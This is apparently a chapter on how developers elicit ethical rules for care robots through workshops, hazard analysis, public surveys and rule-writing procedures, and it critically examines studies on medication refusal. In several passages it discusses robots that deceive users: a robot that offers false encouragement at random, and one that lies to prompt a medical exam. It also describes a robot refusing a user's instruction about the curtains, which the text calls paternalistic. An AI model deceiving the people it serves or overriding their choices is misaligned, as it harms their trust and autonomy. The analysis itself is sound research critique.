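Menon and colleagues suggest turning this phase into a game. A team earns one point for each scenario its partner team accepts as valid, two for agreeing on a preferred behaviour, and three more for conditions under which it would accept another behaviour, if the partner team thinks those conditions are feasible. This encourages teams to look for compromises, but it also rewards them for hiding disagreement. If one member of a team of five thinks the robot should never call the nurse, the others gain two points by talking him out of it and nothing by recording his reasons.

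### The sliding bars

Each team also receives EETAS-TOY (short for "Trade-offs for You"), a solid block that represents the robot, with bars that slide through it. Participants label the bars with competing principles and move them to show how much weight each principle should have. Afterwards they can keep the block as a record or use it to explain their choices to others.

The bars misrepresent many conflicts. Moving a bar towards privacy moves it the same distance away from health, as if every gain in one meant an equal loss in the other. But if a wristband buzzes instead of the robot speaking, the resident gains privacy and may be just as likely to take her tablet. In other cases, a small gain in privacy puts her health at serious risk, such as when the robot keeps quiet about a missed heart drug. Even when the two values do trade off, a bar that is 70% of the way towards privacy doesn't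 determine whether the robot should call the nurse.

Menon, Carta and Foerster partly allow for this. Privacy, for example, may conflict with both security and explaining decisions, and participants can link the bars to show this. They can unlink the bars if they find a design requirement that lets the robot handle each trade-off separately. Before deciding where to put the bar for a single trade-off, teams could also usefully ask whether a different design would remove the conflict.

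The researchers timed how long the teams used the tool in the pilot, not counting fidgeting. On average, the teams used it for 45% of the first phase but hardly at all in the second. It seems to have helped people think of conflicts more than it helped them decide what to do, so the final positions of the bars are weak evidence of what a team concluded.

### What the trials measured

Fewer than 20 people took part in the EETAS pilot at the University of Hertfordshire, most of them through existing contacts with the university or the research team. The participants' average age was 37, 93% had a background in design, and 43% had one in robotics. They discussed a hypothetical home robot using eight of the nine principles. The researchers left out the principle about deception because they considered it too complex.

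Participants rated their own understanding of the ethical trade-offs on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rose from 2.6 before the workshop to 3.8 afterwards among those without a robotics background, and from 3.4 to 4.2 among those with one. Participants also rated the helpfulness of the process at an average of 3.7 out of 5.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they could reason better about a new case. The questionnaire after the workshop asked them to score both their earlier and present understanding, which encourages people to report an improvement. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time reading or chatting about care robots. Menon and colleagues describe the results as indicative trends and claim no statistical significance. They suggest that EETAS may help reach people unfamiliar with technology, because the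 gain was larger among those without a robotics background. But nearly everyone in the pilot was a designer, so the study provides little evidence about people who are wary of technology.

For DEETAS, the facilitator and developers film the scenarios, and each participant watches them alone and adjusts digital bars. The researchers filmed five scenarios with Care-O-bot, a mobile assistive robot, and tested the tool with fewer than 20 people who had no background in design or robotics. About 80% of participants found it very or somewhat easy to use, and 90% usually or always felt in control. Half had to guess how to use it at first, but most had stopped guessing by the later scenarios. The whole study took them 22 minutes on average.

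Menon and colleagues designed DEETAS mainly for people whom workshops leave out, including those who are old or frail. The trial can't show whether DEETAS works for them. The researchers again found participants through their contacts and collected no personal information, so nobody knows whether any participants were old or frail.

The choice of principles also limited what participants could express. In one film, the robot encourages a user to have a medical examination by falsely claiming that other people present have already had one. The researchers listed privacy, long-term health and accuracy as the principles at stake but left out the one about deception, so a participant who objected to the lie could only ask for more accuracy. In a workshop, the participant could have said that the robot was lying, and someone else could have asked whether a lie is ever acceptable for the sake of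 a person's health.

Neither study shows developers what the robot should do. The EETAS participants ranked the eight principles before and after the workshop, but the published results leave out both rankings, as well as the preferred behaviours that the teams agreed on and the bar positions that people chose in DEETAS. Nobody reports having changed a robot as a result. Menon and colleagues planned a larger workshop with users, regulators and a real prototype, partly to find out whether developers could use people's preferences.

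### Looking for ethical hazards

EETAS teams look for conflicts between values, while teams using a related method, EHAZOP (ethical HAZOP), look for any way a robot might cause ethical harm. The online guide *Stories and Computing* defines an ethical hazard as an event, property or characteristic of a system that could lead to such harm. Its examples include addiction to the robot and loss of privacy. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that safety engineers have well-tested methods for finding hazards and a legal duty to deal with them. Neither exists for ethical hazards, so developers often improvise or don't look for them at all.

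*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which participants take one of the robot's functions, part of its physical design, or the extent to which it acts unsupervised. They combine it with one of eight guidewords: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Each combination gives them a "what if?" question about a gap between what the user expects and what the robot does.

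For medication reminders, "early" might make someone ask what happens if the robot prompts the user before breakfast to take a tablet that she should take after food. "Never" might suggest a user who no longer keeps track of her own medicines and misses a dose when the robot fails to remind her. With "in addition", a participant might imagine the robot sending someone a record of missed doses without the user's knowledge.

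Some of these hazards become value conflicts only when developers try to remove them. For example, to keep the user from depending on the reminder, they could make the robot ask her which tablet is due before it tells her. This might preserve her memory and independence, but she could find it patronising, or answer wrongly and take the wrong tablet. An EETAS team could then discuss whether the robot should ask, so the two methods can work together.

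Menon and colleagues tried EHAZOP in two workshops. Five university researchers examined ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and 13 school students aged 13 to 17 examined a smaller humanoid called Pepper. Both groups considered a medication reminder, an offer to set up a video call when the robot detects loneliness, and a suggestion to stretch when the user has not moved for a while. For the reminder, participants thought the user might begin to trust the robot with other medical matters. They also noticed that a user might not have consented to the robot's monitoring, or might have forgotten about it.

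Three of the hazards they found do not appear in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. One was erosion of confidence, where a robot that keeps offering company might convince a user that she is lonely when she isn't. Another was what the researchers call cultural flattening, where the robot's prompts to move about might lead someone whose culture values stillness to lose touch with that culture. Participants also worried that if the robot always offers a call when the user feels bad, she might come to associate company with feeling bad.

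Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP, but they were guessing, since they never held the discussion without it. A stronger test would give a similar group the same robot and the same amount of time, but no guidewords. Both groups in the study also ran out of time and considered only some of the guidewords and functions.

Menon and Rainer report that everyone in the first workshop found the discussion that followed the guidewords the most useful part. They suggest that the facilitator should gradually stop leading and start taking notes. Who takes part may also matter. The students and the researchers both thought of users whose culture values silence and stillness, but the students did so sooner. Menon and colleagues think the difference in demographics was partly responsible, although two small groups are not enough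 to establish the cause.

### What discussion adds to individual answers

Suppose two people both want the robot to tell the nurse when a resident refuses a tablet. One believes missing it is dangerous, while the other thinks the nurse is entitled to know because she is in charge of the medicines. They will disagree when the tablet is a painkiller, but a developer who knows only their answers can't tell what each would want then. In a discussion, someone can ask for their reasons. The first person might then accept that the robot need not report refused painkillers, and the second might accept silence if the resident and the nurse had agreed on it beforehand.

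*The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings* (Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans, 2019) defends a more ambitious kind of discussion, which it calls interpretative dialogue. It starts from people's moral intuitions, which range from gut reactions to considered judgements. These intuitions are a source of knowledge, because years of receiving or giving care teach older people and carers things that an ethical theory may leave out. But intuitions also reflect the prejudices of a time and place. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues that people can expose and criticise these prejudices when they explain themselves to one another.

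The aim resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, except that participants seek agreement with each other as well as consistency within their own views. Older people, carers, managers, policy makers and developers would take part. Managers would have to explain why they want robots, and everyone would discuss who is responsible for what the robots do.

The participants could then change the robot or how the home uses it. If residents and carers felt uneasy about a talking robot, for example, the home could use one that only gives physical help, or let it talk only during physiotherapy. The home could also decide against having a robot and reconsider how it organises care work. That conclusion is harder to reach in EETAS, because participants receive a description of a planned robot and discuss how it should behave. Someone who would rather have another carer has no obvious opportunity to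 say so.

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues expect these dialogues to lead to a shared moral equilibrium, but they call their proposal rudimentary and do not report a trial of it. In the ACCOMPANY groups, formal carers conceded less than older people wanted, and more discussion might not have led them to agree. The proposal also has no procedure for making a decision if participants still disagree. EETAS is much more precise about what people should do in a workshop, and a home holding these dialogues could borrow its scenarios and questions.

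### Who speaks and who is missing

The most confident person in a workshop can easily determine its conclusions. Even when everyone gets a turn to speak, a resident may not want to contradict the carer who helps her out of bed. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues therefore distinguish an equal opportunity to speak from equal standing. Following the political theorist Joan Tronto, they argue that institutions must make special arrangements so that people who are ill, old or disabled are heard.

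In the EETAS pilot, the researchers separated people who knew each other but did not guide the discussions, so nobody was responsible for restraining a dominant speaker. A care home could form one team of residents and another of staff, and have them exchange scenarios to bring their views together. A facilitator could also ask everyone to write down a preferred behaviour before the discussion, and pass on the minority's reasons with the result.

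A more serious problem is that the people most likely to need care robots have hardly taken part. Menon and colleagues note that early adopters of technology are more likely to volunteer for trials and tend to be young, male, wealthy and highly educated. In one survey they cite about social robots, only 5% of respondents were over 55. None of the published trials of EETAS, DEETAS or EHAZOP reports a frail older participant. Designers, researchers and school students may identify real conflicts, but they could miss those that people would notice only after needing help with the toilet.

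Zhong and Schmiedel avoided this by going to the nursing home where people would use the robot. Their interviews covered what mattered to people when staff gave the reminders and what would matter if a robot did. In the residents' focus group, they demonstrated interactions with a real robot and discussed the residents' reactions, so the residents didn't have to imagine a robot from a written description.

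Even well-chosen participants may answer with someone else in mind. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues report that older people often picture the typical robot user as more isolated or confused than themselves, partly to ease their worries about robots. An 80-year-old woman who wants the robot to report every missed tablet may be thinking of her neighbour. The facilitator should ask whether she would want the same for herself.

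## Asking the public by survey

Developers can use an online survey to ask several hundred strangers one question within a day, typically for less than a dollar per response. A workshop, by comparison, may bring together twenty people, most of whom the organisers already know. Survey respondents answer alone, so more talkative participants can't sway them, but they also can't ask what the question means or object that it leaves something out.

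In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems argue that the best way to choose a care robot's rules is to ask patients, relatives, carers and health professionals what they expect of it. If most respondents agree, the researchers suggest, it might be possible to design a robot whose behaviour those respondents would accept. If opinions vary widely, users might have to adjust their robots substantially before using them.

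### Annie refuses her medicine

Vanderelst and Willems tested the idea on a refused medicine. Annie is an elderly woman who lives at home with a robot. Its primary duty is to keep her safe and well, which includes reminding her to take her medicine. One day she refuses. The survey offered twelve actions that the robot might take, in two lists:

| Actions bearing on Annie's privacy | Actions bearing on her autonomy |
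|---|---|
| Take no action | Accept her decision |
| Record the refusal in a private file that only authorised people can open, in an emergency | Repeat the request |
| Text a trusted person Annie has chosen | Refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine |
| Text her doctor | Take away entertainment, such as television and the internet, until she takes it |
| Text a list of people her doctor has chosen, which Annie can't change | Restrict where she can go until she takes it, for instance by blocking a doorway |
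| Text a list of people to notify when problems arise, which Annie can't change | Restrain her and give her the medicine by force |

Respondents first ranked the six actions in each list by how much each action violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Then they read eight versions of the story and selected every action they considered permissible in each. The versions differed only in the illness Annie would develop without the medicine.

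Vanderelst and Willems measured how bad each illness was using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Other researchers had derived these weights from web surveys in four European countries. The mildest of the eight conditions were slightly impaired vision (0.003) and mild anxiety (0.030). Severe neck pain had a weight of 0.229, severe diarrhoea 0.247 and migraine 0.441. The worst were acute schizophrenia (0.778), severe depression (0.658) and severe Parkinson's disease (0.574). Each condition came with a short description in everyday language.

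On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, 304 workers completed the survey. The researchers removed anyone who failed a question checking that they had read the story, who appeared to be outside the United States, or whose internet address occurred more than once. That left 223 people.

### How similarly people ranked the actions

The researchers measured agreement on the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. The formula is:

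W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of people and n is the number of actions. Each action's total is the sum of the ranks people gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If people agree, some actions have low totals and others have high ones, so S is large.

Suppose three people rank three actions in the same order. The rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, and their average is 6, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W is 216/216, or 1. If one person swaps the first two actions, the totals become 4, 5 and 9, S falls to 14, and W falls to 0.78. If every action has a total of 6, W is 0.

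For Annie's robot, W was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, which Vanderelst and Willems call mediocre. With 223 people, W is almost equal to the average correlation between two people's rankings. The correlation is 0.37 if one person ranks six actions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and another ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 5. If the second person instead keeps the first person's order but moves the top action down to fourth place, the correlation is 0.66, close to the figure for autonomy.

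Even a W of 0.64 is possible with little agreement about the actions a developer would find difficult. If everyone put accepting Annie's decision first and restraining her last, but ordered the other four actions at random, W would still be about 0.71. On the privacy list, if everyone agreed only that taking no action was the mildest option and ordered the other five at random, W would be about 0.43, higher than the researchers found. A developer therefore can't infer from W alone that people agree about whether switching off the television is worse than refusing other orders.

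The lower figure for privacy is not very surprising. Most people would consider force worse than a repeated request. But whether it is worse for a doctor or a friend to hear about the refusal depends on Annie's relationship with each, which the story does not describe.

### From permissions to five rules

The survey combined twelve actions with eight illnesses, making 96 pairs. For about half of them, more than 75% of respondents agreed on whether the action was permissible.

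Respondents were more likely to allow an action when the illness was more severe, especially if the robot would pass on information. In straight-line fits to the results, the average share who allowed an action on the privacy list rises from about 45% for mild vision impairment to 67% for acute schizophrenia, while the share for the autonomy list rises only from 32% to 43%. The difference between the two slopes is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

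Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the areas of agreement:

1. The robot should always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. It should never restrain a person.
3. When the patient would develop acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
4. When the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. When the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

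They used "severe" to mean Parkinson's disease, depression and schizophrenia, and "less severe" to mean the four conditions with the lowest weights. The constraints in the fifth rule were taking away entertainment, restricting movement and using force. They regard these rules as evidence that the method is feasible, cheap and transparent. They consider it transparent because anyone can read the rules and see which answers they came from, which would be harder with machine learning.

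Rules 2, 3 and 5 follow fairly directly from the answers. People who consider it impermissible to restrain Annie think the robot should not do it, and people who consider it impermissible to do nothing think the robot should do something. But rules 1 and 4 turn a permission into a duty. A respondent who ticked "text her doctor" said that the robot may do so, but might have preferred that it text Annie's sister or only repeat the request.

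Malle (2021) distinguishes four classes of moral judgement, including evaluations and judgements about norms, which researchers have often treated as one thing. A survey about which actions are permissible can rule some out, but to find the behaviour people prefer, developers would also have to ask which of the permitted actions the robot should choose.

### What the numbers leave unsettled

If people agreed on about half of the 96 pairs, the other half remain unsettled, including most of the hard ones. When the illness was mild, respondents disagreed about whether the robot could tell anyone. For the worst illnesses, they disagreed about texting people on a list that Annie could not change and about limiting her autonomy.

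The five rules do not cover all the areas of agreement. They apply to 34 pairs: eight for repeating the request, eight for using force, one for doing nothing, nine for recording and informing, and eight for taking away entertainment or restricting movement. None covers refusing Annie's other orders, although this is probably the easiest way for a robot to put pressure on her. The fourth and fifth rules also leave out migraine. If a patient would develop a migraine, the robot should ask again and never use force, but it has no guidance on whether to tell the doctor or switch off the television.

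Some of the pairs that count as settled may have passed the 75% threshold by chance. The standard error for a share p among n people is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 2.9 percentage points at 75% and 223 people. The 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points, so a result of 75% is compatible with a true share between about 69% and 81%. The researchers would need to observe a little over 80% to be reasonably confident that the true share exceeds 75%.

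The 75% bar is a choice. Vanderelst and Willems wanted rules that people accepted almost unanimously, but at 75% agreement, about 56 of the 223 respondents disagree. The table compares this with bars of 60% and 90%. Its last column assumes that the shares of people permitting each action are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which would produce the researchers' figure of about half at the 75% bar. The real distribution may differ, so the other two entries are only illustrations.

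| Bar for agreement | Respondents who disagree at the bar | Margin of error | Pairs settled, if shares are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89 | ±6.4 points | 77 of 96 |
| 75% | 56 | ±5.7 points | 48 of 96 |
| 90% | 22 | ±3.9 points | 19 of 96 |

On the same assumption, around 22 pairs would be so close to the 75% bar that another sample of the same size could easily put them on the other side. Raising the bar would probably leave the ban on force in place but might remove the duty to inform a doctor. That duty matters more in practice, since few companies plan to sell a robot that gives medication by force. A sensible developer might set different bars for different actions, such as 90% before the robot discloses anything without Annie's consent but only 60% before it repeats itself.

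The researchers also checked whether people disagreed about permissions only because they disagreed about how invasive the actions were. They recalculated the shares using each person's own ranking, comparing one person's third most invasive action with everyone else's third. Agreement did not improve. People who consider an action equally invasive apparently still disagree about how bad an illness must be to justify it, which in Ross's terms means that they recognise the same reasons but weigh them differently.

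The survey also can't separate the effect of an illness's severity from that of the patient's capacity. The two conditions with the highest weights are mental illnesses, and their descriptions mention losing touch with reality or being confused. Someone who let the robot text the doctor in those versions may have thought that the harm was severe, or that Annie could not decide for herself, even though she was not yet ill when she refused. The fourth rule also covers Parkinson's disease, which suggests that severity has some effect of its own. A better test would compare physical and mental illnesses with similar weights and state whether Annie understands what she is refusing.

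None of the illnesses would kill her, so the rules don't cover cases where missing a dose could be fatal, which is where Ramanayake and Nallur thought the case for alerting someone was strongest. In every version, she is also certain to develop the illness if she skips the medicine. Real patients usually face a probability, such as a slightly higher risk of a stroke for each missed tablet, so a developer would have to guess how people discount an uncertain harm.

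### Who answered

Vanderelst and Willems wanted to consult patients, relatives, carers and health professionals, but their respondents were Americans aged 19 to 67, with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. The margin of error describes how much the results would vary if the researchers recruited again from the same website, so it can't show what people of 85 who need help with their medicines think.

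People who need care seem to view care robots differently from people who don't. Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, asked an American online sample to imagine living in a nursing home, where a human or a robot would bring them a drink or help them wash. Participants who did not need care felt much less comfortable with the robot than with the human, especially when the task was bringing a drink. Among those who said they needed nursing care, comfort did not differ between the robot and the human.

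The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and attitudes to robots. So replacing the 34-year-olds with healthy 75-year-olds might not solve the problem, and developers may need to recruit people who already depend on care. But Schönmann and colleagues measured comfort, and a woman who is comfortable with a robot in her room might be just as angry as anyone else if it reported her to her doctor.

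Age may matter as well. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* reports a survey of nearly 5,000 people, conducted with Chiba University in Japan. The respondents included older adults, caregivers, relatives and robot developers. Younger adults and women were the most open to using robots. If openness to robots makes people more willing to let robots intervene, a survey with too many young respondents will overstate how much intervention the public accepts.

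McNair, Okan and colleagues, in *Age Differences in Moral Judgment*, found that older adults' moral judgements were more deontological than younger adults', relying more on duties and prohibitions and less on outcomes. Older respondents might therefore be less willing to trade Annie's privacy for better health. But they might also feel more strongly that a carer has a duty to report a missed dose, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

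The results also depend on whether people are judging someone else's choices or protecting their own. In the Annie survey, people allowed the robot to intervene more as the stakes rose. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, appears to find the opposite. In high-risk settings, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritised the user's control.

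The two results are compatible if people want control when they are the user and safeguards when the user is somebody else. That would be a serious problem for developers who survey the general public, because nearly all of their respondents would be thinking about somebody else. A survey could test this by asking half of the respondents to imagine that they are Annie and to say what the robot may do when they refuse their medicine.

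Industry experts are not obviously a better choice. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who identified ten social values of care robots in focus groups with caregivers and care recipients. Experts from the care and robot industries then ranked these values, putting technological innovation and the benefits for labour and health at the top, and autonomy lower down. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, by contrast, people who received or gave care mostly put autonomy above everything except safety.

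### Who owns the robot

In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, invited Robohub readers to vote on the question *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* The initiative pointed out that a care robot may belong to the patient, a hospital or a worried relative. In its earlier poll on whose life a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident, some people chose the passengers because they had bought the car.

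The poll used the cases of Emma, who wants alcohol, and Jack, who wants junk food. Respondents chose whether the robot should never, sometimes, often or always comply, first if the patient owned it and then if someone else did. The poll received 325 responses. More than three quarters thought the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. The results were similar for both patients.

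Most of the shift in answers was from "always" to "never". Nearly half of those who said a patient's own robot should always comply said somebody else's robot should never comply. Everyone who chose "never" for the patient's own robot also chose it for somebody else's. Yet when the initiative asked directly whether ownership should affect the decision, respondents split evenly.

The published figures don't show that respondents contradicted themselves. More than a quarter must have switched from some degree of compliance to none, but about half said that ownership should matter, and everyone who switched may have been among them. To check, the initiative would have to report how the respondents who said that ownership shouldn't matter had answered the questions about Emma and Jack.

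The effect of ownership is also hard to interpret morally. One respondent thought people should be free to do whatever they want with their property. If developers adopted that view, Emma could have her whisky if she bought the robot, but not if she was too poor to buy one and the health service lent it to her. Yet the condition of her liver and her right to make decisions about her own life are the same in both cases. Ownership may be a proxy for something more relevant, such as the terms on which she accepted the robot. If a hospital lent it to her for a treatment programme she had agreed to, the robot's refusal would at least follow from that agreement.

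The Open Roboethics Institute's *Results* sorts respondents' comments into three attitudes. Some put personal autonomy first, some put the patient's health or the good of society first, and others looked for a compromise. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the robot's programming together. Another surprised the organisers by wanting the robot to be wrong once in a while, because that is part of being human.

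The organisers recruited readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, so the percentages describe only those readers. The more useful finding is that people's answers changed greatly depending on who had paid for the robot, which the Annie survey never mentioned. Respondents may have disagreed about Annie partly because they made different assumptions about who had paid for her robot.

### Lay people and ethics experts on deception

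A group led by researchers at Georgia Tech asked whether deception is ever acceptable, again using a case about medicine. An older adult is learning to sort pills into a container, makes mistakes and may give up in frustration. False encouragement might keep her practising, but she could go home wrongly believing she can sort her pills correctly. In a second scenario, someone plays a board game with a child and could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

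*Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* reports 100 survey responses from lay people, collected on Mechanical Turk in January 2020. A month later, the researchers invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses. Lay people made their own ethical choices, while the experts judged what a person would decide using utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care or virtue ethics. The questions varied by whether the learner was doing acceptably or badly and whether she was calm or frustrated.

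*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), by Chen, Surendran and colleagues, reports that when both learners performed badly, lay people were cautious about having the robot deceive the older adult, whose task of sorting pills was riskier. The experts reached the same conclusion under every framework except social justice theory. This suggests that developers may not have to choose among the other theories before forbidding a robot to praise someone who is sorting pills dangerously.

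But the experts were not giving their own views, so the study does not compare public and expert opinion. An expert who thinks Kant was badly mistaken could still accurately report what a Kantian would do. The expert sample is also small. With 22 people, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points, and a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 21 points, compared with about 10 points for the 100 lay people.

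The older adult and the child differ in more than risk, since an adult has a claim to autonomy that a child may lack. The group later surveyed new lay participants and added two scenarios, one about a board game with an adult and one about teaching a young child to swim, which together make it easier to separate age from risk.

The most questionable step is turning the survey answers into behaviour. In Chen, Arkin and colleagues' *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot has a store of cases for each framework and another for lay opinion. It identifies how well the learner is doing and whether she is frustrated, then finds the closest case under the chosen framework. Each case contains probabilities for deceiving and for telling the truth, which the researchers derived from the survey. The robot chooses between deceiving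 and telling the truth at random, according to those probabilities.

Suppose 70% of respondents want the robot to tell the truth and 30% want it to offer false encouragement. If the robot chooses at random with those probabilities, it will deceive the learner about three times in ten. Over ten similar mistakes, the chance that it tells the truth every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Hardly any learner would be treated as the majority wanted every time, and no respondent asked for a robot that lies at random. A threshold like Vanderelst and Willems's ignores the minority's answer, but it produces behaviour that some respondents endorsed.

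The scenarios were also about two humans. *From HHI to HRI*, by Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, discusses the same project and calls it "largely an open question" whether the answers apply to robots. A teacher who tells a struggling pupil "you are doing well" may be expressing affection, and people may forgive the teacher for that reason. They may be less forgiving when a company has programmed a robot to say it.

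### What a survey misses

The story about Annie gives no reason for her refusal. The medicine may make her sick, she may have taken it already, or she may have decided the treatment isn't worth the trouble. A good nurse would ask before doing anything else, but the twelve actions don't include asking Annie why. Respondents had to imagine a reason or answer without one, and two people who ticked the same box may have imagined different reasons. Comment boxes help a little, as they did for the Open Roboethics poll, but nobody can ask a follow-up question.

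The wording and the list of options can also affect the answers. "Take no action" and "accept her decision" describe nearly the same behaviour, but the first sounds negligent and the second respectful. Including an option to restrain Annie by force may make texting her doctor seem mild. Developers can test for framing effects by giving each random half of the sample a different wording, but this requires a large sample. If 223 respondents are split in half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 13 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so smaller effects could easily go unnoticed.

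Respondents also have to imagine the details of the robot. Vanderelst and Willems suspect that this explains some of the disagreement they found. They cite a survey in 27 European countries in which over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from care, and contrast it with studies of robots in use, where attitudes were generally positive. They expect more agreement about a particular robot in a particular setting. That is plausible where people disagree because they fear what the machine can do, but details about the robot are less likely to resolve a disagreement about whether a daughter is entitled to know that her mother has stopped taking her tablets.

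A story describes one refusal on one day, but a user lives with the robot for years. This matters for the first of the five rules, under which the robot repeats its request. Respondents considered this very acceptable and not a violation of autonomy, but the survey did not specify how many times the robot would ask. If Annie takes medicine twice a day and the robot repeats each request once, she could hear 730 extra requests in a year.

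People who manage their own medicines may be less tolerant of being asked to confirm things. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), participants compared three levels of automation, and the fully automatic one was the least popular overall. But several of the 11 older adults interviewed favoured it because it demanded less memory and physical effort, and repeated confirmation could become another task for them. One of these interviewees still wanted to confirm anything that might be the wrong medicine, and another interviewee was afraid of handing safety decisions to code. A developer who relied on the overall ratings would have built a system that some likely users found tiring.

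People's views about what is permissible may also differ from what carers do. The aged care workers interviewed for *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* knew that residents have a right to refuse, yet the responses they described ranged from helping a resident make an informed choice to persuading her or overriding her. Residents who had refused medicine remembered staff respecting their decision. Most relatives did not know of any refusals but assumed that staff would tell them, which would probably surprise some residents. A survey of only one of these groups would give a developer a misleading picture of normal practice.

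When opinion divides evenly, the developer may not need one answer for everyone. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes some people who feel safer with monitoring and accept the intrusion, and others who reject sensors even when these could help them. It recommends respecting both choices with cautious defaults and settings that users can see and reverse. One participant in the survey by Londoño and colleagues also thought that care should adapt to each person, but doubted that standardised technology could easily do this.

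Annie could then decide, before she ever refuses a tablet, whether the robot may text her doctor and about which medicines. But many users will never change a setting, so the developer still has to choose the robot's default behavior. A survey could reasonably inform that choice if the respondents depend on care themselves and say which action they would prefer, as well as which ones they would permit.

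## Writing principles as rules with exceptions

The survey about Annie produced five rules in ordinary English, but none is specific enough for a robot to follow. "Take some action" does not specify which action, and "always repeat the request" does not specify how often. Most of the guidance from workshops, codes and statutes is even less specific, so developers have to turn it into instructions with a trigger, a response and exceptions.

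Townsend and colleagues describe a five-stage procedure for this and apply it to their dressing robot. They call the results SLEEC rules, after five overlapping kinds of norms: social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. "Empathetic" refers to the empathy designers need in order to notice when things are going badly for the user. Townsend and colleagues don't expect to build empathy into a machine. They offer the procedure as a proof of concept for a robot still under development, so their example shows how the stages fit together but not how well the rules work in actual use.

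### From principles to a first rule

In stage one, the developers and the people they consult list the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. They can draw on Ross's duties, laws, professional codes, religious and cultural texts, and the advice of users and carers. For the dressing robot, the list includes beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

In stage two, the developers choose proxies for these principles, which are things the robot can detect or do. No sensor can detect autonomy, for example, so they use the user's assent and her instructions. They divide privacy into visual privacy, which matters while she is partly clothed, and informational privacy, which concerns her data. They treat non-maleficence as avoiding physical and psychological harm.

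Roboticists then list what the robot can do. This one has speech and voice recognition, a touch screen, a link to a support team, control over the lights and curtains, and cameras that track the user's posture and limbs. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls. The group discusses how each capability could affect each proxy. For example, the link to the support team protects the user's health, but a video call might show her undressed, so the robot can also make voice-only calls.

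These connections suggest preliminary rules, for example that the robot should tell the user when it can't find a garment, and that it should call support by video when she is distressed and fully dressed. The rule that Townsend and colleagues develop furthest is simpler: the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to.

A proxy never fully captures what it stands for. If a tired woman says "yes" because she can't face an argument, the robot has her assent, but her answer is weak evidence of what she wants. Developers also can't write a rule about distress for a robot that can't detect it. They can add a microphone to detect distress, but that creates new privacy problems.

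### Adding the exceptions

In stage three, the group looks for concerns, or cases where obeying a preliminary rule could damage something that matters. Following the curtain rule respects the user's autonomy, but the neighbours could see her if she is undressed when she gives the order.

In stage four, the group decides whether the concern amounts to a conflict and, if so, tries to resolve it. Here it does, because the robot cannot both obey the order and keep the curtains closed. Townsend and colleagues consider privacy more important while someone is dressing, so they add a defeater, a condition under which the rule gives way to another response. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

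In stage five, the group labels the rule by type, records its effect on each principle, and rates how severe the effect is. The new exception is good for privacy and for explaining the robot's behaviour, but bad for autonomy. It may also harm the user psychologically, because she could become very upset when the robot refuses. Townsend and colleagues rate that harm as highly severe, so the rule goes back to stage three and acquires a second exception:

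> When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The recorded effects are now good for autonomy and psychological health but bad for privacy. The group could add more exceptions. Townsend and colleagues mention a possible one for when it is dark and the lights are off, since nobody could then see in. The group would stop once further exceptions no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule, though the list may still be incomplete.

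Under the second exception, the robot would judge the user's distress from her voice and face. Townsend and colleagues note that the law may require developers to tell people about such emotion recognition, so they add a rule that the robot should inform her.

A more basic objection to the finished rule is that the privacy at stake belongs to the user, who is the one asking for the curtains to be open. If she knows that she is undressed and that people can see in, the robot's refusal is paternalistic. More likely, she has forgotten. A human carer would probably say, "You're not dressed yet. Shall I still open them?" This gives her the information and leaves the decision with her. Under the rule as written, the robot would refuse again if she calmly repeated her order, but would obey if she became highly distressed.

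The rule also fits badly with another that Townsend and colleagues wrote. When the robot dresses someone, it should close the curtains, unless the room is on the third floor or above. The rule about opening curtains has no such exception. On the fourth floor, the robot could therefore dress a woman with the curtains open, but if they were closed, it would refuse to open them until she was dressed.

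### Why the principles have no ranking

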